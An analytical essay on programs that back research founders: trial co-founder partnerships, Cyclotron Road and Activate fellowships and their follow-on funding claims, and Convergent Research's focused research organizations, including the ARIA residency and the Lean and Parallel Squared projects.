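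Founders of successful companies argue too, so studying only failures can't show how much conflict matters. A researcher would have to measure conflict early, in companies that later survived as well as in those that closed. In Greenberg and Mollick's data, companies with solo founders, who have no co-founder to fall out with, closed less often. That is consistent with conflict being a common cause of failure, but also with the other explanations for the gap. Conflict probably causes a fair number of start-ups to fail, but we can't work out how many from the 65% figure.

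### How a trial partnership is supposed to work

A trial lets two people who can't work together find that out while it is still easy to stop. Suppose a chemist wants to build an open database of battery materials and has just met a software engineer. The two might spend a week entering 50 materials and asking three laboratories whether they would use the result. This is enough work for them to disagree about something, such as whether to throw out unreliable measurements, and for each to learn whether the other does what they promised. On Friday they decide whether to continue. Because everyone else in the program is making the same decision, either can stop without accusing the other of anything.

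A one-week trial is often wrong about whether two people would make good long-term partners. Suppose 100 pairs of strangers try working together for a week, and 20 of them would make good long-term partners. If the trial gives the right result for any pair 80% of the time, 16 of the good pairs stay together, but so do 16 of the 80 bad ones. If these 32 pairs do a second, equally accurate trial, about 13 good pairs and 3 bad ones are left.

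The second week therefore raises the share of good partnerships from half to about 80%, but by then 7 of the original 20 good pairs have split up by mistake. These invented numbers favor the method because they assume that the second week gives independent evidence, when two people who are polite to each other for one week may well be polite for two.

People also need a partner who can do what they can't. In Boss and colleagues' experiment, students who chose teammates to work on an assigned idea formed teams whose members' preferred tasks complemented each other less well. TinySeed, which backs software start-ups, says the best teams combine complementary skills with shared values and mutual liking, but that only about 10% of start-ups form this way. A program could help with complementary skills by giving the chemist a first trial partner from outside chemistry, but the two would have to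 find out for themselves whether they like each other.

If the chemist and engineer part after the first week, they have lost only a week. Suppose they instead start a company, split its 100 shares equally, and the engineer leaves after 18 months. Without an agreement about leaving, he keeps 50% of a company that the chemist now has to build without him. Many start-ups avoid this through *vesting*, under which founders earn their shares gradually, often over four years. On that schedule, he would have earned 18 months' worth out of 48, or 18.75 of his 50 shares. Once the company cancels the rest, he owns about 27% and she owns about 73%. This is much better for her, but she still has to explain to every new investor why someone who left owns more than a quarter of the company.

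A nonprofit has no shares to divide, so a break-up is simpler in that respect. But a funder may have given the grant because of the founder who is leaving, and the two founders may disagree about who can use the data or publish the results. They can agree on data use and publication in writing during the trial. The trial is less likely to reveal a scientific disagreement that takes a year to appear, such as whether the database is accurate enough to release.

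### Training people or sorting them

Matching could train people to choose partners, divide work and run an organization better. It could also just sort them, by helping capable people find suitable partners and showing others that they would rather not start anything. Sorting can be useful without any training, since a good pair may achieve something that neither person could alone. But the difference matters a lot for people who leave without a company, as most participants in Entrepreneurs First seem to. Training gives them something useful for their next job, but if the program only sorts, most of them have given up several weeks to help other people find partners.

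Some evidence suggests that founders learn from the people around them. Hasan and Koning (2019) ran an experiment at a start-up bootcamp, reported in *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance*. Among teams whose members had no earlier connections to others at the bootcamp, when nearby teams performed one standard deviation better, the team's own prototype was better by two-thirds of a standard deviation. Teams with many earlier connections talked less to their neighbors, and their neighbors' performance made no difference to theirs.

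These were connections to other people at the bootcamp, so the result doesn't show whether friends make good co-founders. It does suggest that a program of strangers depends heavily on whom it admits, because a strong team will help its neighbors and a weak one may hold them back. However, the improvement was in a prototype, and a team can improve a prototype by borrowing another team's idea without becoming better founders.

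A randomized trial in India comes closer to measuring a lasting change. Innovation Growth Lab, which supports experiments on business policy, reports in a summary that founders advised by other founders with a more hands-on management style were more likely to change how they managed. Eight months later, they had lost fewer staff and more of their firms had survived. But the founders in the trial were already running companies, and advice from another founder is only one part of what a matching program offers.

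Becker, Ebbers and Engel (2023) tried to separate sorting from influence by following people through a five-month accelerator, a program that helps young companies grow. People with social ties to each other tended to have similar levels of passion for founding companies. The researchers attribute 34% of this similarity to people seeking out others like themselves and 57% to passion spreading between them, most strongly within start-up teams. They found no significant sorting or influence for passion for inventing, so enthusiasm for the science may not spread the same way in a research program. Participants chose their own contacts, and the percentages depend on the statistical model being right.

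Training can also cause sorting. Innovation Growth Lab's *The effects of education on entrepreneurship activity* describes a randomized trial of short, intensive training with 553 science and technology start-ups in American coworking spaces. Trained start-ups were more likely to close, and closed sooner, than the control group. The survivors were more likely to raise outside money, and raised more of it. Training may have improved them, or it may mainly have persuaded the founders of weak companies to quit, which would make the survivors look stronger on average even if none had improved. The closures aren't necessarily bad, because founders may be better off quitting a hopeless company early.

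A program could test whether trial partnerships train people by assigning places in them by lottery and giving the applicants who miss out the same money and time to look for a partner on their own. Everyone would then do a two-week project with a stranger from outside the program, and judges would score the work without knowing who had been through the trials. Nobody would be working with the partner they found, so if people from the trials did better, the difference would probably come from training rather than a good match. To measure sorting, the program could have participants do a similar project with the partner they chose and see how much better they do than with the stranger.

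With about 100 people in each group, an evaluator would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a training effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the same size as the benefit of choosing an idea in the German experiment. Detecting an effect half that size with the same probability would take about 400 people in each group. A two-week project also wouldn't test skills that matter only later, such as keeping a team together after an experiment fails. A program that wants research founders would therefore need to follow the same people for several years.

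## Cyclotron Road and Activate: fellowships for scientists who start companies

Suppose a materials scientist finishes her doctorate with a coin-sized membrane that separates lithium from salt water. To learn whether it would be useful in a factory, she needs to make a much larger one and run it for months. Her university has little reason to pay for this, because enlarging the membrane may not produce a paper. An investor will usually want to see the larger membrane before paying for it. So she may well take a job elsewhere and abandon the project.

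Cyclotron Road, a fellowship at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, pays scientists like her for two years to do this in-between work. The nonprofit Activate, which grew out of it, now runs similar fellowships across the United States. Fellows in both programs arrive with a technology, and some with a co-founder, so selectors choose a person and a rough project together rather than relying on matching strangers.

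The idea came from Ilan Gur, whom Fortune (2016) describes as a former director at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for risky energy research. Gur argued that companies built on new physical science often spend years on research before they have a product, but small businesses receive only a small percentage of government research money. Long, a researcher whose laboratory produced one fellow's technology, said in Lab Manager's *Cyclotron Road Researchers Hit Their Stride* that new materials are slow and expensive to develop, and that most investment firms aren't looking for that kind of business.

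The gap may be narrower than this suggests. Within about two years, the first six projects had won more than $10 million in competitive state and federal grants and raised over $5 million from private investors. Public money for such work existed, so these scientists may have mainly lacked a place to work and the time to apply for it.

### From one laboratory to a national program

Gur joined Berkeley Lab in 2014 to start the program, and the first fellows arrived the next year. In 2016, a nonprofit then called Activation Energy began managing the program with the lab, according to Cyclotron Road. The nonprofit renamed itself Activate and, with a grant from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization, set out to run the fellowship elsewhere. It started in Boston, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as Berkeley Lab's *Activate to Expand the Cyclotron Road Fellowship Model* (2019) reported.

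The U.S. Department of Energy set up the Lab-Embedded Entrepreneurship Program (LEEP), which places founders in national laboratories. The department's *What is LEEP?* lists four sites: Cyclotron Road, Chain Reaction Innovations at Argonne, Innovation Crossroads at Oak Ridge, and West Gate at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. A scientist at the host laboratory mentors each fellow.

Activate has groups in Berkeley, Boston, Houston and New York, and a fifth, Activate Anywhere, for people elsewhere in the US. It has grown more slowly than planned. According to a notice from IEEE, the engineering society, Activate planned to take 100 new fellows a year by 2025. It took fewer than 50 that year, and Activate (2026) announced 50 new fellows for 2026.

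Cyclotron Road belongs to both networks. Of the 11 people who joined it in 2026, Activate selected and funded three, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). The department and Activate therefore count many of the same companies in their results, and adding their totals would count those companies twice.

### Two years of pay, and no shares in return

Activate currently offers a living stipend of $100,000 a year, $12,000 a year for travel and training, and $100,000 in total for research. That comes to $324,000 over two years, plus help with health insurance and moving costs. Only one founder per company gets the money. A second founder can join the training and events but has to find an income elsewhere.

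Activate charges nothing and takes no shares, according to UCSF's *Activate Fellowship for Entrepreneurial Scientists & Engineers*. At the price Entrepreneurs First pays for its first investment, $324,000 would buy about 21% of a company. But because Activate earns nothing when a fellow's company succeeds, it has to keep raising money. Activate's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2025) shows that 56% of its revenue came from government contracts and 42% from foundations and individuals.

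If our materials scientist joins, she spends a week in June at a retreat with all the current fellows. She then takes a weekly course on starting a company and meets with her local group every two weeks. She also meets regularly with the group's managing director, who has usually founded a science company. She must work on the project full time, and she can't stay in her old laboratory under her former supervisor. Activate believes people learn to lead by directing their own work. It wants fellows to own their inventions and claims no rights to them itself.

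Alexis Harroun joined in 2023, straight after her doctorate, with an early idea for a more efficient rocket engine. Her managing director encouraged her to take a National Science Foundation course in which scientists interview possible customers. Within six months she had settled on engines for moving spacecraft already in orbit. Her company, Juno Propulsion, later won a NASA prize that will pay for a test flight.

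A fellow doesn't have to end up with a fast-growing company. Activate tells applicants that they may license the technology instead, or discover that it has a fatal flaw. Early slides from Cyclotron Road list "license or open source" as one outcome, alongside venture capital and sale to a corporation. In this respect the fellowship suits researchers better than Entrepreneurs First, because fellows don't have to find a product in 12 weeks.

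One recent fellow company, Tatta Bio, is a nonprofit that Andre Cornman and Yunha Hwang founded in 2024 to make genetic data easier to search. People at 530 institutions now use its tool. During the first year Hwang got the chance to start her own laboratory at MIT, so Cornman took over as chief executive and she became chief scientist. The change seems to have gone well, but any program that backs people runs the risk that founders will step back, because the best of them will keep getting other offers.

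### Choosing a person who already has a project

Activate chose its 50 fellows for 2026, who came from 41 companies, from more than 850 applications. Founders of the same company apply together, so about 5% of applications succeeded. The rate was similar when Cyclotron Road was smaller. O'Connor reported that one early group of 14 came from 235 applicants, or 6%.

Applicants need a bachelor's degree and at least four years of research or engineering experience. They must be leading the commercial development of a technology for the first time and have raised no more than $2 million, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Activate Fellowship*. Most have experimental data showing that the basic idea works.

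The application is about five pages long. Outside scientists and industry experts judge the project, and by the final round more than ten of them have reviewed each application. Activate also invites these reviewers to 45-minute video sessions where finalists pitch and answer questions. A committee for each location then chooses the fellows. Activate says it selects primarily on the applicant's strengths, ahead of the project, and looks for people who can build a technology and lead a team.

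So the committee has much more information about an applicant than Entrepreneurs First has when it admits someone without a company idea. The committee can ask an expert whether the membrane is likely to work. But it doesn't watch the applicant work for several weeks before committing two years of support, and a good pitch is weak evidence that someone can manage people.

Activate also turns down projects that are already on a successful path, and applicants who fail to show how the fellowship would change their prospects. This is admirable, because a program that wants impressive results has an incentive to choose projects that would succeed anyway. It is also hard to do well, because the committee has to guess from an application what would happen without the fellowship, and applicants know which answer will help them.

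### The totals from 2021 to 2026

The year-end figures below come from Activate's annual report, the early 2023 row from its presentation *Seeding Entrepreneurs*, and the March 2026 figure from its *Over Five Billion Reasons to Believe* (2026). The last row combines the fellow and company counts in Activate's *Our Flagship Program* with the funding total on its home page.

| Date | Fellows | Companies | Follow-on funding | Claimed leverage |
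|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 103 | 74 | $0.57 billion | 15 times |
| End of 2022 | 142 | 106 | $1.1 billion | 24 times |
| Early 2023 | 142 | 106 | $1.3 billion | 29 times |
| End of 2023 | 188 | 141 | $1.9 billion | 31 times |
| End of 2024 | 249 | 197 | $3.6 billion | 44 times |
| End of 2025 | 294 | 235 | $5 billion | 50 times |
| March 2026 | about 300 | over 235 | over $5.5 billion | not given |
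| October 2026 | 353 | 281 | $6.5 billion | not given |

These totals are more consistent than those of Entrepreneurs First, and money raised is a more reliable figure than a valuation. But by the end of 2025 the companies had earned only $160 million in revenue, about 3 cents for every dollar they had raised. That isn't surprising for companies that have to build factories before they can sell much, but it means their commercial success is still mostly untested.

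According to the 2023 presentation, companies also raised an average of $5.7 million during the fellowship. A few large deals may have pulled this average well above what a typical fellow raises. More than two years after Harroun joined, Juno, which Activate presents as a success, had raised $1.2 million.

The published survival rates are high but are weaker evidence of success than they appear. Activate said in 2025 that 96% of its companies were still active, but more than half of them had joined in the previous three years, and many founders were still receiving a stipend or had only recently stopped. On an older page, the U.S. Department of Energy reports a "92% Startup Success Rate" for LEEP, and defines success as still operating ten years after completing the program or having been bought by then. According to the same page, the program had been running for only ten years. No company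 could have finished a two-year fellowship ten years earlier, so the figure must measure something else.

### How Activate arrives at a 50-fold return

Leverage here seems to mean the money that companies raised divided by the money spent on their founders. If a fellowship costs $300,000 and the company later raises $15 million, the leverage is 50 times. O'Connor's article made an early version of this comparison, between $13 million of support from Cyclotron Road and more than $100 million raised by fellows, which is a leverage of about 8 times.

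Activate gives no formula and describes the spending in different ways. The 2023 presentation and Activate's *A Fellowship with Proven Impact and No Limits* refer to every dollar spent to support the fellowships, but the annual report refers to "donated dollars". If Activate counted only donations, it would leave out the government contracts that provide more than half of its revenue.

The ratio of 50 probably counts only the money that goes directly to fellows. Dividing $5 billion by 50 gives $100 million, or about $340,000 for each of the 294 fellows, which is close to what a fellow receives directly. But Activate spent $31.6 million in 2025, when it had about 106 fellows at any one time, or nearly $600,000 for each two-year fellowship. Earlier fellowships probably cost less, so we can't apply this figure to all of them. Still, a ratio that included staff, offices and fundraising would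 probably be well below 50. It would be lower again if it included what the Department of Energy spends on its own fellows at Berkeley and on the equipment they use.

The larger problem with the ratio is that Activate credits the fellowship with everything a company raises, even money invested eight years later because of what the company has done since. If the companies would have raised $4 billion of their $5 billion anyway, the fellowship would have added only $1 billion, and the leverage would be 10 times. In its presentation, Activate avoids this problem by asserting that the companies "simply wouldn't exist" without it. That may be true of some of them, but it is hard to believe that it is true of all 106.

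Follow-on funding also includes government grants. When the government pays for a fellowship and later gives the company a grant, the grant counts in the ratio as a return on the fellowship, although taxpayers paid for both. The grant may be a good use of money, but it isn't evidence that the fellowship attracted private money.

### Five companies and most of the growth

Cyclotron Road's companies went from $1 billion to more than $3 billion in follow-on funding in less than 18 months. Berkeley Lab listed the main deals behind the rise, and the five companies with the largest sums were these:

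| Company | What it works on | New money | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve | Jet fuel from captured carbon dioxide | $645 million | Private investors |
| Fervo Energy | Geothermal power | $321 million | Private investors |
| HOPO Therapeutics | Drugs for heavy-metal exposure | $228 million | Government |
| Brimstone Energy | Low-carbon cement | $189 million | Government |
| Antora Energy | Batteries that store heat | $150 million | Private investors |

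Together they account for about $1.5 billion, or roughly three-quarters of the increase. The program had supported 84 start-ups by then. One company, Twelve, brought in almost a third of the new money, so the total depends heavily on whether it happened to join.

The timing is just as uneven. Cyclotron Road (2024) put the total at more than $1.9 billion in September 2024, about three months before the announcement of $3 billion. Anyone who judged the program that September would have thought noticeably less of it.

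HOPO's award raises another doubt, because its fellow, Julian Rees, had joined only about a year before Berkeley Lab reported the money. A company that can win such a large drug-development contract so quickly was probably well advanced when he arrived. The fellowship may have helped, but it probably doesn't deserve credit for all $228 million.

Activate's national total is also concentrated in a minority of companies. In July 2026, Berkeley Lab said that Cyclotron Road's 100 companies had raised more than $4.9 billion. Activate then reported $5.5 billion for over 275 companies, including the Berkeley ones. If the two organizations count in the same way, the Berkeley companies had raised nearly 90% of the money, though they were only a little over a third of the total. Their age must explain a lot of this, because Berkeley had the only fellows for the first few years.

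Fervo will probably make the total even more lopsided. Berkeley Lab reported in July that Fervo had recently raised $1.89 billion. Activate's total grew by less than that between the end of 2025 and October 2026, so it can't include all of that money yet. Once it does, this one deal will make up more than a fifth of the total.

### Nobody has published a comparison with rejected applicants

There seems to be no published evaluation that compares Cyclotron Road or Activate fellows with similar people who didn't get in, so we have only testimony. Etosha Cave, one of Twelve's founders, says the company would not exist without Cyclotron Road. She is in a good position to know, and her claim is believable because the company needed a laboratory to build its first prototype. But the laboratory chose whom to quote, as Entrepreneurs First does with its testimonials.

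The closest evidence comes from a different program, which trained technology entrepreneurs. Lyons and Zhang compared people it accepted with finalists it turned down, and found that participants were more likely to go into entrepreneurship later. The association was weaker for people who had already founded a technology company, which offers some support for Activate's policy of taking first-time founders. However, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the training from the program's selection of people who were already more likely to become entrepreneurs. Going into entrepreneurship is also much easier than making a new technology work.

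Activate could do a similar study of its past finalists, comparing what those who narrowly missed a place did over the next five years with what those who narrowly got one did. Two features of its selection would complicate this. More than a quarter of applications in 2025 came from people who had applied before, so some of those rejected one year become fellows the next. Activate also turns down some projects because they are already doing too well, so its rejected applicants include a few who would raise a lot of money without help. The study would need to leave these out to avoid making the fellowship look less useful than it is.

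### What the laboratory supplies besides money

Cyclotron Road's founders wanted to use equipment the government had already paid for. Greentech Media's *A Leaner Launchpad for Hard Energy Technology* describes their plan to bring people with very early ideas to Berkeley Lab, where they could use its instruments and work with its scientists. A start-up could not buy a supercomputer or a nanotechnology center, and it may need one for only a few weeks.

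Berkeley Lab gives several examples in an article on the program's first ten years. Fervo pumps fluid through cracks in hot rock and needs small particles to hold the cracks open. Little was known about how these particles behave at such high temperatures, so Fervo co-founder Jack Norbeck worked with the laboratory's scientists on an experiment to find out. Daniel Sun used materials from the laboratory's nanotechnology center to make a filter that removes heavy metals from wastewater. He then ran it continuously in factory-like conditions, which he says reduced the risk enough to interest investors. Our materials scientist needs this kind of test for her membrane.

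Expertise may matter more than equipment. Will Liberti's company, Morphosis, is developing a wearable device that reads nerve signals, and it used the laboratory's supercomputer for machine learning. He found the staff's knowledge of how to handle very large datasets more valuable than the computing power. A company with $100,000 can rent computing time from many suppliers, but it would struggle to hire several specialists for a few days each, or to know which ones it needed.

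About a fifth of the grants that the first six projects won went to their collaborators at Berkeley Lab, so the lab's scientists have a reason to help. This makes the arrangement easier to sustain than one that relies on goodwill, but some of the follow-on funding therefore went back to the lab.

Activate's expansion could show how much the host matters. Activate has no laboratories of its own. Outside Berkeley, fellows may use a partner's facilities or spend their research money on renting space, and members of Activate Anywhere have to find facilities near home. If a national laboratory makes a large difference, Berkeley fellows should do better than fellows who joined elsewhere in the same year. The published totals can't be used to test this, because they combine Berkeley companies from 2015 with Houston companies that are barely two years old. Median results for each location and year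 would be more informative, although applicants rank the locations they want, and those with the most demanding experiments may choose Berkeley.

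## Convergent Research: finding leaders for focused research organizations

Suppose the materials scientist with the lithium membrane decides that a problem across her field matters more than her own device. Laboratories keep inventing membranes, but nobody knows how long most of them would last in real salt water, because each laboratory tests them differently. She wants to run 2,000 membranes for a year each and publish the results for anyone to use. She would need chemists, mechanical engineers to build the test equipment and programmers to run it. Activate's $100,000 for research would cover little of this work, and she would have no product to sell at the end.

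A *focused research organization*, or FRO, is a time-limited nonprofit start-up that builds one research tool, dataset or capability for other researchers to use freely. Convergent Research helps people set up FROs. When Marblestone and Gamick launched the first FROs, they looked for projects that would need 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years. Each project had to make important new experiments possible and involve work that universities, companies and government laboratories could not do.

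The membrane survey seems to fit. Twenty people at $250,000 each a year, including equipment, would cost $25 million over five years. A university laboratory relies on students who need papers of their own, and a company would probably keep the results secret. The original membrane does not fit, however good it is, because mining companies would pay for it. *Get involved*, Convergent Research's advice to applicants, lists "Do my startup idea, just with nonprofit funding" as a common mistake.

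Another mistake is to propose hiring 20 excellent researchers and letting them all follow their own ideas. Such a plan could easily meet the limits on staff, money and time, but an FRO needs one goal that the whole team works toward. This requirement rules out a lot of good science, including most research done before anyone knows what to build.

### How Convergent looks for missing tools

Marblestone and Gamick compare technology to the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where players have to acquire simple capabilities before advanced ones. They want FROs to work near the trunk, on capabilities that many later inventions will need. Their main example is cheap DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of sequencing a million base pairs of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and scientists now use sequencing for things its early developers never expected.

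Convergent searches for similar gaps through what it calls roadmapping. Its staff question leading scientists, hold workshops and hire fellows to study what a field lacks. Convergent Research's *About us* lists some of their questions, such as which constraints limit what is possible today and whether there is a way around them. A workshop and a paper on one area cost about $60,000. Staff then drop the ideas that an existing kind of organization could carry out, and try to predict how the results of the remaining ideas would reach users.

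They also invite proposals. According to Marblestone and Gamick, scientists rarely sketch projects of this size unprompted, because they have experiments to run and papers to write, and planning a $30 million organization is a waste of time if nobody might pay for it. An open call produces some ideas that would not otherwise exist. This seems right, since even an ordinary NSF proposal takes about three weeks. It also means Convergent can't use the number of unsolicited proposals to estimate how many good projects there are.

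Marblestone and Gamick think there may be 100 to 200 gaps that suit an FRO, but this estimate is very rough. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) reaches about 100 by assuming 20 fundamental fields with "a few bottlenecks each". That requires five per field, and three would give only 60. Even 60 would be several times as many as Convergent has taken on, so the exact number doesn't matter much yet.

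Convergent also consults experts about whether a project could harm society, and it has turned down three or four potential FROs because of such risks.

### Finding a leader and a donor

If the materials scientist sends Convergent a few pages about her survey, staff will discuss it with her and with membrane experts, then ask whether any donor they know might be interested. Convergent doesn't pay for FROs itself, so it helps a team develop its idea only once a funder is interested enough. The team then writes a long technical proposal, with milestones and a plan for getting the results to users, and outside experts help review and improve it.

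A donor who gives $10 million or more can be the main backer of a new FRO. Someone with $1 million can join later and make the gift depend on the team's progress, or can pay potential founders to test the idea full-time before they finish the proposal. Since 2021, Convergent has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 funders to launch almost a dozen FROs. That is roughly $35 million each, if nearly all the money goes to them.

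Donors therefore have much of the power that customers and investors have over a company from Entrepreneurs First. But they use it earlier, when the team may have built nothing, and they don't need the product themselves. A donor who cares about brain research may never look at a proposal about membranes, so an able leader with a good idea can fail at this stage because no donor is interested in the subject. Convergent's close contact with funders could also steer its search toward subjects those funders already like.

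The people Convergent backs are often much further along in their careers than Entrepreneurs First participants. Marblestone and Gamick say the founders, leaders and technical staff of their FROs include people who have led large projects, helped to start big corporate research laboratories or chaired university departments. A donor can assess their track records and a detailed plan. This makes Convergent a weaker example of betting on unproven people, but a useful one for a field that needs leaders for large teams.

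Convergent, which calls itself a "science studio", also offers donors a catalog of ideas it has already reviewed. Like a venture studio, it can start with an idea and look for someone to lead it, but it also accepts scientists who bring their own ideas. It would be useful to know which route has produced better leaders. Scientists who thought of a project will probably care about it more, while a search lets Convergent look for someone who is good at running an organization.

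Marblestone told IEEE Spectrum, in the article *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding*, that planning an FRO with academics takes a few conversations because they don't always know how they would manage $50 million and a professional engineering team. "You really need a CEO," he said. For the membrane survey, our scientist could become chief scientist while somebody who has built a factory runs the organization.

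### The British residency

In Britain, Convergent tried a more systematic way of preparing leaders, in partnership with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. Convergent invited people who lived in Britain, or would move there in 2026, to propose FROs in ARIA's opportunity spaces, which are broad research areas such as programmable plants. It wanted to launch at least one FRO and to test how to train scientists to found one.

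Convergent received nearly 100 applications and chose five founding teams for a six-month residency, during which they developed their proposals. One aim was to find people who could do work that ARIA wanted and no existing organization was set up to do. In April 2026, Convergent and ARIA announced two new FROs from the program, having hoped for at least one.

Meridial, the larger of the two organizations, received an initial £14 million from ARIA. Its founder and chief executive, Mehmet Fisek, wants to build a microscopy platform that can follow the connections between brain cells in a living animal over long periods. He explains in the announcement (Convergent Research, 2026) that researchers who want this much detail often have to study tissue removed from the brain and guess how it was changing. Echo Labs, led by Kaja Wasik, received £7 million to build data systems and models for measuring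 and forecasting the condition of ecosystems.

At $1.35 to the pound, the awards come to about $19 million and $9 million, both below the $20 million that Marblestone and Gamick originally gave as the minimum for an FRO. These are initial awards, so the final budgets may be larger. Starting small would match a change in Convergent's thinking, because Marblestone and Gamick now want ways to give a team just enough money to find out whether a full-sized FRO is practical.

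The two launches would be a better test of the residency if someone other than ARIA had funded them. ARIA set the areas in which teams could apply, then paid for both organizations. Its decision is good evidence that the teams had produced plans it liked. But the launches alone don't show whether Fisek could have persuaded ARIA to fund a microscope without spending six months in a residency.

The other three teams matter at least as much for judging whether the program trains founders. The five teams' concepts ranged from environmental data-sharing, which probably became Echo Labs, to hardware-enabled governance of AI. The latter means building features into computer chips that would let someone check or limit how people use them, for example by recording how much computing a chip has done. Neither of the new FROs works on this. Convergent Research did not mention the other three teams when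 it announced the launches, so it is unclear from the announcement whether they gave up, found another funder or were still looking for one.

Any of these could be a reasonable result. If six months of work persuaded a team that its idea was bad, it saved a donor from spending $20 million to learn the same thing. If the idea was good and ARIA had other priorities, the residency prepared a leader but left them with no organization to lead. An evaluator would need to ask each team why it stopped and what its members are doing two years later.

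A University of Glasgow study may answer some of these questions. According to the university's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025), Gemma Milne and her colleagues planned to interview people involved in the residency and examine its documents. They are also looking at whether British public funders should change their eligibility rules, which may exclude new kinds of research organization. When the university announced the project in December 2025, before the two launches, it had no findings to report. Milne is working closely with Convergent's British branch, which should give her good access but makes the study less independent. Without a comparison group, she also won't be able to measure how much the residency helped.

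### Recruiting was easier than expected

Before Convergent had launched anything, people worried that good scientists would not want to join an FRO. Scientists who joined would lose the freedom to choose their own problems. They would also give up the chance of a secure university post, or of shares in a successful company, to work for an organization that would close in about five years.

Marblestone and Gamick say that attracting people has not been an obstacle. Even Nobel laureates have approached them to ask whether an FRO would suit a project. FROs offer competitive salaries but still find it hard to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid positions. Convergent responds to the worry about short-term jobs by saying that people who build an important new tool will be the leading experts on it when the FRO ends.

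This is encouraging, although the evidence comes from people who agreed to join. Almost a dozen FROs with up to 30 staff each need around 300 people at most, and the first FROs may attract people who are unusually keen on the idea. Staffing 100 FROs could be much harder. The answer about future jobs is also less reassuring for someone who joins an FRO that fails, since few employers will need an expert on a tool that didn't work.

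### Why the early milestones worked badly

In its first plans, Convergent borrowed from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, which writes numerical targets into its contracts. Convergent's older *About Focused Research Organizations* included fixed targets in its definition of an FRO. A team had to reach "prespecified, quantifiable technical milestones" and could change its strategy but not its goals.

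Suppose our materials scientist promises to have 500 membranes under test by the end of her second year. After eight months she finds that the seals around the membranes fail before the membranes do, so her measurements are useless. She could still meet the target by testing 500 membranes with bad seals. Or she could spend six months designing a better seal, miss the target and have something useful by the fourth year. A sensible funder would want her to fix the seals, but a contract that held her to the target would give her a reason to test the 500 membranes instead.

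Marblestone and Gamick found that they often could not predict the right milestones years ahead. They now advise teams to have a clear long-term aim, which they call a "North Star", and to set specific intermediate goals that can change. Teams revise their near-term goals several times a year. For the survey, the long-term aim might be that any laboratory can look up how long a given type of membrane lasts. The intermediate goal might change from "test 500 membranes" to "make a seal that survives for three months", and the quarter's tasks might include hiring an engineer who has worked on pumps.

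The new approach keeps a few go/no-go points to test whether the project makes sense at all. Our scientist might agree to stop if, after 18 months, two copies of the same membrane still give completely different results in her equipment, because a large survey would then be pointless. The seal problem is a setback on the way to the same goal, so it should not be a reason to stop.

A team in trouble can always find a reason to change flexible goals, so someone outside the team has to tell a sensible change from an excuse. Convergent tries to do this by sitting on the boards of its FROs and dealing with their donors. Marblestone and Gamick say it holds teams to their most important milestones and helps them argue for a change of direction. It can probably do both with a team it knows well, but it has an interest in its FROs appearing successful. A donor might do better to have an expert with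 no connection to Convergent judge the go/no-go points.

Convergent tries to secure as much of an FRO's budget as possible before launch, because a team that runs short halfway through will struggle to raise more. This lets the leader concentrate on the work, but donors who have already committed all the money have less power to end a bad project. Gifts that depend on progress avoid this problem, but they leave staff less certain that they will have jobs next year.

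### Help with running an organization

Some scientists' trouble with quick decisions and new staff probably gets worse as an FRO grows. If our scientist's pump supplier goes bankrupt, she may have a week to choose another while 20 people wait, whereas in her old laboratory she could have spent a month comparing pumps. She is also used to publishing only when she is sure of a result, but other researchers may learn more from a partial dataset this year than from a perfect one in four years.

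FROs now bring in executive coaches and experienced managers early, which should help with this. Convergent also handles some personnel work centrally, can guide changes to an FRO's senior team, and has begun to bring in new leaders in groups so that they can learn from one another, as in the British residency. Marblestone and Gamick mention difficult personnel changes but, understandably, don't name the organizations or explain what went wrong. Those details would be very useful to anyone trying to work out which scientists make good leaders.

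An FRO's leader must also persuade people to use the result. A working prototype isn't enough, so Marblestone and Gamick want the team to do product development by talking to users and building what they need. Each FRO recruits a committee of experts for advice and introductions. Finding users resembles selling, even though the product is free, and an excellent instrument builder may have little interest in it.

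### What the first FROs have produced

By 2025, Convergent had publicly announced seven FROs and had three more in preparation. Most claims about their results come from Convergent and its supporters, and some are better evidence than others.

Parallel Squared Technology Institute works on proteomics, the large-scale study of the proteins in a sample. Marblestone and Gamick say the institute has described methods for analyzing nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026), Daniel Correa, the federation's chief executive, describes what seems to be the same advance as a 27-fold reduction in cost.

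Running 27 samples at a time can cut the cost of each by much less than 27-fold. If it costs $100 to run the instrument once and $20 to prepare each sample, one sample on its own costs $120. Running 27 together brings that down to about $24 each, a fivefold reduction, because each sample still needs $20 of preparation. The saving depends on how much of the total goes on running the instrument, so a laboratory would need to know its own costs before relying on the 27-fold figure.

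Parallel Squared also has ongoing collaborations with academics and contract research companies. This is a good sign, since these groups could presumably spend their time on something else. It would be stronger evidence if unaffiliated laboratories used the institute's methods to make discoveries.

Lean FRO has a stronger claim to wide use. It develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and adds them to get 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. A person might accept "this is obvious" in place of a step, but Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what the proof has already established. Mathematicians can therefore rely on a long proof by someone they have never met.

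Many mathematicians have adopted Lean, and according to Marblestone and Gamick it has become important for using AI to prove theorems. Users choose it because it helps them, so adoption is a kind of market test without prices. But Lean already existed when Convergent identified it as a useful platform, and a boom in AI has made tools for checking proofs much more valuable, so some of its growth would have happened anyway. To estimate the FRO's contribution, an evaluator would want to know which improvements its staff made and whether volunteers or a company would otherwise have made them.

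Convergent's choice still looks good. Marblestone and Gamick picked mathematics early on, when it wasn't obvious that a subject people can do with pen and paper needed better infrastructure. The leaders of the mathematics organization also already had a product with users, whereas our materials scientist would have to build her test equipment before anyone could tell whether it was useful.

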